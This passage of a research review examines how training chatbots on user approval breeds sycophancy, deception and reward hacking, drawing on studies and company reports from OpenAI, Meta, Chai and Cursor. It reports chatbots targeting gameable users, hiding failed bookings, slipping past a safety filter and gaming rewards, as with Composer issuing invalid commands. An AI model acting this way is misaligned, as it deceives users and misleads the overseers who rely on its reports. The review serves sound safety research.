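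The reweighting formula shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose the base policy encourages a bad habit 10% of the time. Gameable users score encouragement 2 points above discouragement, and everyone else scores it 2 points below. If the prompt reveals which group a user belongs to, training at pressure 1 raises encouragement to 45% for gameable users and lowers it to 1.5% for the others. These rates don't depend on the group's size. If 2% of users are gameable, average encouragement falls from 10% to 2.4%, and a company that looked only at the average would conclude that its chatbot had become safer. If the prompt reveals nothing about the user's group, the majority's ratings outweigh the minority's, and encouragement falls to 1.6% for everyone.

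The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In another version, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility. When both groups began with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation and often misidentified them. With equal numbers in each group, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

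The chatbot therefore served users with opposite tastes using a single policy, as the mathematical models allow. The raters followed the same instructions in every round, so these experiments show amplification in the chatbot's behaviour but do not test whether users' own preferences grow stronger.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. First, they mixed examples from existing safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data, but it did improve scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem, since the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all.

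The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the filter's four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed many of these subtler replies, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

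In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Blank's team had a similar problem when filtering preference pairs.

### Competing for a simulated audience

Approval can also come from an audience that chooses between competing messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two eight-billion-parameter models write sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

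GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages. The model being trained then learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred. This resembles one round of the picking loop that Ferbach's team analysed, with two options. In a second method, called text feedback, the model being trained also learned to predict the simulated people's comments on the messages.

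The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points. GPT-4o looked for misstatements, meaning misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other tasks. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, education and income.

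| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with misstatements, before and after (%) | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | +40% | +6% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 | +14% | +47% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | +27% | +8% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | +26% | +2% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | +189% | +77% |
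| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 | −29% | −3% |

The table doesn't show a steady trade-off between approval and truth, although El and Zou conclude that competitive success consistently erodes alignment. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misstatements but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. The sales increases are also very small. Llama's is about three pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three runs of the GPT-4o check, the rate was the same before and after training.

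Qwen's disinformation on social media increased by much more than the variation between runs. With the simpler method, though, disinformation rose by 139% for the first audience and fell by 12% for the second.

By contrast, training increased both models' win rates in every task, with both methods and both audiences. It also increased populist language in the election statements every time. El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to many kinds of people, while the appeal of disinformation may depend on details of a person's life and outlook. If so, training on approval reliably makes messages more popular, but whether it also makes them less accurate depends on the audience.

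### Fixed rewards and fresh labels

Neither of these experiments compared training schedules, but other researchers have done so while studying over-optimisation against a fixed reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the policy's answers usually improve at first, then often get worse by human standards while the reward model's scores for them keep rising.

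Measuring this with human raters would take very many ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a setup where a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. Researchers train smaller reward models on the gold model's preference labels, and can check at any point whether the gold model still scores the policy's outputs highly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used this setup to test fresh labels. The gold model had seven billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and most of the reward models 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared new pairs of answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those comparisons.

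In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once it had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the same fine-tuned model stayed above zero at similar distances. Keeping all labels from earlier rounds worked best, but it also gave the last reward model about four times as much data as the first.

Training each reward model on only the newest labels is a fairer test because the amount of data stays the same. This also prevented the collapse. Recent labels probably help because they cover the kinds of answers the policy has begun to give. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

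The policy's starting point also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with new reward models. Starting each round from the same model therefore helps keep earlier mistakes from carrying over, in addition to preventing the same preference from compounding.

Fresh labels corrected the reward model in this experiment because the gold model's preferences were fixed and the policy couldn't influence them. Such labels can correct a reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer, but not the raters' own biases. If raters favour agreement by 0.2 and the reward model has exaggerated this to 1, new labels should bring the figure back towards 0.2, not to zero. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained also received fresh ratings in every round, but their raters rewarded harmful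 answers, so the new ratings reinforced those answers.

None of this work directly compares offline with online training on users' approval. Wolf and colleagues say that earlier research on offline, online and hybrid versions of DPO mostly studied sample efficiency, or how much a method can learn from a given number of labels. Comparing sample efficiency can't show whether online training strengthens users' tastes, because testing that would require raters whose tastes change with what they read.

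### When simulated users change their minds

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people whose beliefs change. These people had opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1 Nano, read everyone's opinions and gave the group a combined view. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their opinions. The researchers put the latest opinions in the authority's prompt as a substitute for retraining the model.

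On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two opposing camps, with an average opinion near the middle. After 200 rounds, almost all of them were near 0.9, so many had abandoned their original view. Preference amplification would instead have made each camp more committed to its own view.

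It is less clear why the group moved to an extreme, since averaging two balanced camps would have left it in the middle. GPT-4.1 Nano simulated both the people and the authority, so even a slight bias in how it summarised or revised opinions could have pushed everyone in the same direction every round.

The paper's mathematical model shows how such a group could become certain of something false. One AI and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown quantity, and each person collects their own noisy evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence even though it is partly based on their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

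Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies this borrowed confidence by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If the product is below 1, the echoes die away and people eventually reach the truth from their own evidence. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of an answer that rests largely on its early errors. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. The researchers point out that people may trust a pooled opinion less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and other sources of information could counter the loop.

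They also looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models on a third-party website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study.

Over the whole period, though, the variety of messages fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The results are compatible with a feedback loop but don't isolate its effect, because a new version differs from the old one in more than the user data it learned from. Users' messages can also become less varied without their beliefs becoming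 more fixed.

### How much depends on the scripts

Much of what the chatbots learned depended on the instructions given to the simulated users. For example, the rater for a gameable user with a spending problem was told that the user wanted the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend". A real person might have been grateful for a warning, and a traveller who arrived at the airport without a ticket would stop approving of the chatbot. These experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often real approval would produce such behaviour.

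Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users with such tastes would be enough. Their results support this when something in the conversation identifies those users, but the simulation had far more feedback than a company would get from the same number of conversations. If users react to one answer in a thousand, as with the heart button at Meta, and 2% of them are gameable, a million answers yield only about 20 reactions from that group. A large company's models give many more answers than that, but its users' reactions are noisier than the ratings of a language model following instructions.

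El and Zou asked people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training on text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience. This is evidence that the simulation predicts approval in sales, but it doesn't show whether people would still approve after finding a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented details.

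The other result is from a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters about the answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues cite it because they did not test real users. Misleading raters this way is much milder than encouraging drug use, but the study shows that people, like scripted raters, can reward a convincing wrong answer.

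## Records from chatbots trained on users' reactions

The simulated users in these experiments approved of whatever the researchers told them to. Companies that run chatbots can train on the reactions of real people, who can dislike an answer, ignore it or leave. OpenAI, Meta, Chai Research and Cursor, which makes an AI programming editor, have all described using such reactions. Each company chose what to publish about its own product, but most reported failures as well as successes.

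### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was too eager to please. That night they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

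OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback, without enough thought for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, OpenAI gave a more technical account. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations). It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift.

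Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives agreement a tilt of −0.5, and three separate changes each add 0.2. If the base policy agrees with 30% of false beliefs, training at pressure 5 without the changes lowers agreement to 3%. With any one change, agreement falls to 9%, still far below the original 30%. With all three, the tilt becomes +0.1 and agreement rises to 41%.

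Neither account reports a version trained with everything except the thumbs signal, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from users' approval. It is also unclear how new the signal was. The first account describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but according to the second, this update introduced it as an additional reward. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that there is no evidence of a broad effect. The later findings by Bhattacharjee's team on user profiles are a reason to suspect memory more than OpenAI does.

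OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they also relied on approval. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, and it generally scored well on stored test questions. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. If people enjoy flattery, a trial that counts their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will favour the same answers as a reward built from those ratings, so the trial could hardly have caught this mistake.

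Afterwards the company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help if the company asks people a month later whether the advice turned out well. If it counts return visits instead, it could create the incentive Krueger's team described, in which a system scores better by changing its users. Another remedy was to let people choose among several personalities, the kind of feature that later led to ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

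OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports on the model's testing, claims significant advances in minimising sycophancy. A company can reduce sycophancy by dropping the thumbs signal, outweighing it with other rewards or training against sycophancy directly, and the claim alone doesn't show which of these OpenAI did.

### Meta's test of heart reactions

Meta ran the comparison that the April episode lacked. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

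| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approx.) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The evidence for the 28% rise at the highest weight is strong. The 9.7% rise is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers. The interval also assumes that prompts are independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

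The helpfulness score, which reflects paid annotators' judgements, fell by 16% at the highest weight. Han and colleagues generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated, so the drop probably doesn't mean that users and annotators want different things. They argue that training can do only a limited amount of optimization, so optimizing for hearts leaves less for the other goals. OpenAI gave a similar account of a new signal that diluted an old one. A user signal can therefore do harm even when it doesn't conflict with accuracy.

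The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers stayed about the same length. They asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and training at the highest weight made such messages four times as common. When one user typed gibberish, the model trained at the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye.

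This is behavioural amplification caused by real users' approval, since the comparison was randomised and little else could explain the result. But the amplified trait was warmth, which is not in itself sycophancy. Han's team did not count how often the models endorsed false beliefs. There is some reason to worry that they would have, because the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where much of what people want is a friendly tone.

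Users who click a heart are rating a single answer, with no alternative beside it. To test whether such ratings can predict which of two answers people prefer, the researchers took Anthropic's public helpfulness data, kept only one answer from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these separate answers predicted people's choices only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. With enough clicks, a developer therefore loses little accuracy by never asking users to compare answers.

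The heart model also predicted changes in hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change. Han and colleagues propose using the model, along with checks on safety and accuracy, to block versions that users would like less. This would select for user approval at release even if no version had been trained on hearts.

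### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, which Meta built with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. This makes the paper an unusually detailed account of batched retraining.

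After each release, the team collected recent conversations and filtered them for privacy and safety. Trained annotators ranked alternative answers by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. The team then generated several answers to recent user prompts, used the highest-scoring ones for supervised fine-tuning, and finished with preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the approval therefore came from annotators, though users supplied the conversations and some secondary signals.

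Training appears to have started from the same Llama 3.1 model each time, which should limit compounding. However, the new example answers came from recent models and could pass on those models' habits.

Meta tested each release on randomly chosen users for seven days. "Breadth" measured how regularly people engaged during the week, and "depth" how much they engaged if they engaged at all. Seven of the eight public versions improved on both. Version 14, for instance, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Two versions also gained from new ways of generating pictures, so training on users' approval wasn't the only cause. Between the first and last versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy answers became less common.

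### The failure of version 12

Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model trained on user traffic had scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12.

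Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now treat a gap between the two models as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%. In Bradley-Terry terms, a 60% win rate is a reward lead of 0.4 and 70.7% is a lead of 0.9, so the rule limits optimisation pressure. The company also noticed that real users chatted less with the bad version, but this test would not have stopped a version that flattered people and kept them chatting.

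The team had also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer instead. The predictor therefore favours a long answer over a useful question.
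- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and wishes for a good night, so the predictor rewards flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a very different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the type of task without judging the answer.
- A user who was already happy may approve of whatever comes next, and the predictor gives the latest answer credit for that mood.

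The third problem can matter when an answer changes what the conversation looks like, for example by turning an ordinary chat romantic. Otherwise, a bonus for the type of task is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when the answers are compared.

Nie and colleagues say that the second problem reproduces the sycophancy found in ChatGPT, but the likeness is only partial. OpenAI described a model that also validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which is much worse than saying goodnight effusively. The agreement with Han's team is more striking, since hearts in one product and thumbs-ups in another both came to favour farewells.

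Because of these flaws and the failure of version 12, Meta now uses the two predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, and trains on the highest-ranked ones. The paper does not say that version 12 was trained directly on thumbs-ups. Ranking has a weaker effect than reinforcement learning, but it still pushes the model in the same direction, and does so again with each version.

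### How quickly stored approval goes stale

The records from the characters are also relevant to offline training. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in its newest batch of data, but only 56% to 58% in the three batches collected over the next three months. In live chats, where the annotators talked to the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Meta had kept the annotators' instructions much the same, so the most likely cause is that the conversations and the answers had changed.

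If a company kept optimising against such a model, its training signal would soon be close to noise. That limits how long a fixed set of approval data can keep pushing a chatbot towards what people like, but errors like those that made version 12 fail could still easily happen.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train two copies of one model for engagement, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, so fresher prompts made the training more effective. But the comparison changed the age of the prompts, not the age of the users' approval data, so it doesn't measure how much a live feedback loop adds.

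A chatbot can also pick up a habit from recent conversations without being rewarded for it. Nie's team removed emojis from the answers before scoring, so that the reward model couldn't favour answers that used them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The team attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If a product retrains on its own conversations, those earlier turns come from its previous version, so a trait that was once rewarded because users approved of it could keep spreading after the developer has corrected the reward. Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

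### Chai and the meaning of a return visit

Chai Research had used continued conversation as an approval signal several years earlier. Its app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on records of what users did after each answer. The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, was not trained further. It wrote four answers to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

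The choice of signal made a large difference in a 30-day test on new users. The figures are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The training signal that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. Training the chatbot to avoid answers that annoyed users enough to request another was twice as effective at bringing them back, though it hardly lengthened conversations. Engagement thus includes at least two things, conversation length and return visits, and training a chatbot to increase one may do little for the other.

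Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave the full four stars in 84% of their ratings, so a four-star rating hardly distinguished a good answer from an ordinary one. A reward model that predicted whether users would give four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted whether they would give at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. The rare low ratings seem to have been more informative than the high ones.

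Irvine and colleagues hoped to retrain the chatbot and the reward model alternately on the latest conversations, a similar cycle to the one Meta later ran. Their experiments measured chat length, retries and return visits, but not what made the selected answers appealing, which could have been flattery, better jokes or fewer mistakes.

Such figures also can't show that anyone's preferences grew stronger. Suppose one group uses a flattering chatbot for a month, another uses a frank one, and the first group chats 10% more. Flattery may have been more fun throughout the month, or a month of it may have made people want more. Either could account for the 10% difference.

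A company could separate them by giving both groups the same mixture of flattering and frank answers in the second month. If the previously flattered group approved of flattery more than the other group did, its taste would have changed. Meta's random groups would have suited this test, but Nie and colleagues report only what users did during the week of each trial. The results for the three heart-trained versions have the same limitation. More hearts for a warmer chatbot show that people liked the warmth, but they may have liked it just as much before. Questions about users themselves need other kinds of research, including studies of how people rate conversations that harm them.

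### From monthly releases to five-hour cycles

Most chatbots still learn from their users in large batches, if at all. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, says that most developers train on static datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and Meta's eight public versions in nine months match that pace or somewhat exceed it. Cursor trains and releases new models much faster.

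Its Tab model suggests the next change while a programmer is typing, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Cursor turns each reaction into a reward. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of being accepted, showing it earns on average

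$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. Releasing a new version and collecting the reactions for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, and the model had mainly learned to keep quiet when it was likely to be wrong. Approval can teach restraint when the reward includes a price for being rejected.

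Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the online course Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects reactions to the current version, updates the model, tests it and releases the result, as often as every five hours. This is still batched retraining, but the batches are so short that it comes close to online training. In a trial, users kept 2.3% more of the model's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

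Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictor, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. The direction of the error depends at least as much on how the developer turns reactions into rewards as on what users want.

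Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, because people who are trying to get work done won't put up with them. This is probably truer of programming than of conversation, since users can discover within minutes that code doesn't run but may take a year to discover that advice about a café was bad. They also argue for fast updates, because they say training on stale reactions makes over-optimisation more likely, which fits Meta's experience. But testing for large regressions every five hours could miss a slow drift over dozens of versions.

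The large laboratories' statements from 2026 are more guarded, or vaguer. Meta's researchers call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.6 system card that it continually iterates on its models and that launched models differ slightly between snapshots. This shows that the models keep changing after release, but not that users' reactions drive the changes. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, Elon Musk promised in February that his company's chatbot, Grok, would improve every week from use and feedback. This is a second-hand report of a promise, and "feedback" could equally mean bug reports or thumbs-ups.

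Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk's company SpaceXAI has since bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. It is not yet clear whether SpaceXAI will apply five-hour cycles to a general chatbot. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations and trained on their employees' reactions. So far, every product described here has pooled its users' approval to train one shared model. A separate model for each organisation would be closer to Kalimeris's recommender.

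## Studies of what approving chatbots do to users

Meta's trials could not show whether a warmer chatbot changes its users. Such a chatbot could strengthen an opinion the user already had, such as the belief that a sister was to blame for a quarrel. It could also strengthen the user's preference for being agreed with. A firmer opinion may be harmful in itself, but it affects the next round of training only if it makes the user more likely to approve of responses that agree with them.

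Most experiments measure people's opinions within minutes of a single conversation. Far fewer follow the same people for weeks, long enough to detect a lasting change.

### After one conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their imagined behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a disapproving chatbot.

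Everyone then gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated difference, in points, between the ratings of people who received flattery and those of people who received disapproval.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first study | Imagined conflict, second study | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
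| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Still, an effect of a full point on a seven-point scale is large for one conversation. The chatbot's flattery was also realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. When the researchers tested 11 such models on 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had blamed, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

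The first study also found that a warm, human-like tone in the replies made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth was the trait that became more common when Meta trained on hearts, so Meta's result doesn't imply that its users became surer of themselves. A company also can't expect a cooler tone to prevent the effects of agreement.

In the second study, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective.

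The experiments have one serious weakness as evidence of amplification because they compared flattering replies with disapproving ones. Flattery may have raised people's confidence, criticism may have lowered it, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition but found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this problem by using a second model call to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blaming the other person isn't quite the same as feeling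 in the right, but the result suggests that some of the large difference in Cheng's experiments came from the criticism.

### Politics and self-image

In politics, there is better evidence that agreement itself changes people. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, some participants discussed subjects such as abortion or gun control with a chatbot told to validate their beliefs, and others with one told to challenge them. A third group used a chatbot without special instructions, and a control group talked to one about cats and dogs.

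Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to the preprint's abstract, the challenging chatbot reduced extremity and certainty, but Futurism reports no reduction compared with the control group. Both could be right if the abstract uses a different comparison, such as people's own earlier answers. The discrepancy matters less for amplification than for whether a frank chatbot could moderate people's views.

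The one-sided facts in the validating chatbot's answers changed people's attitudes, while the validation increased their enjoyment. By the covariance formula, a reward based on enjoyment would favour one-sided facts only to the extent that validating answers tend to contain them. A developer who could separate the two could therefore keep the validation and remove the one-sided facts that harden opinions. That could be difficult, because people saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, and might well give a balanced answer a thumbs-down for bias.

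After talking about politics with the validating chatbot, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an effect on users spreads beyond the subject of the conversation, though it spread to their self-image and not to their opinions on other issues.

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can also check whether greater confidence is justified. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, and a chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared more and less sycophantic chatbots as helpers for novices. They differed mainly in that the less sycophantic one changed more of the novices' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. The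 more sycophantic one therefore did harm largely by leaving mistakes uncorrected. Leaving a mistaken belief as strong as before isn't preference amplification, though the user loses a chance to learn.

These immediate effects are larger than those of the video recommendations that Liu's team tested, which barely changed policy views. A chatbot may be more persuasive than a video because it answers the particular argument a person has just made. But Cheng's and Rathje's experiments did not show whether the new opinions lasted even a month, and views expressed just after a conversation can fade.

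### What users approved of in real conversations

Experiments assign people to a flattering chatbot, whereas in ordinary use people choose what to ask and can push for the answer they want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't tell from a transcript whether the harm had occurred.

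A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. Agreeing with a questionable belief counted as moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

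Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

In conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude validated what the user already believed more often than it invented false information, which was rare. Users then built on the validation, and most of these conversations escalated, sometimes from a first suspicion to an elaborate story of surveillance and persecution. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop between user and chatbot, but escalation is overrepresented in the sample. The researchers looked for it only among conversations already rated moderate or severe,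 and a conversation that escalates is more likely to be rated that way. Some of these users might have become just as convinced without Claude.

Sharma and colleagues measured users' approval in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of risk. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. When they showed signs of having adopted a false belief, it was above average. Users can therefore penalize errors they notice within the conversation, but they have no reason to complain if they have been persuaded of something false.

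The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker Claude. But the researchers found similar patterns across topics, so the higher approval isn't just due to people rating more generously when they talk about relationships than when they ask for code.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. A feedback loop could cause this, but people may instead have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes also decline, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. The share with moderate or severe risk grew within the riskiest subjects too, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the growth.

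### Anthropic's test of a preference model

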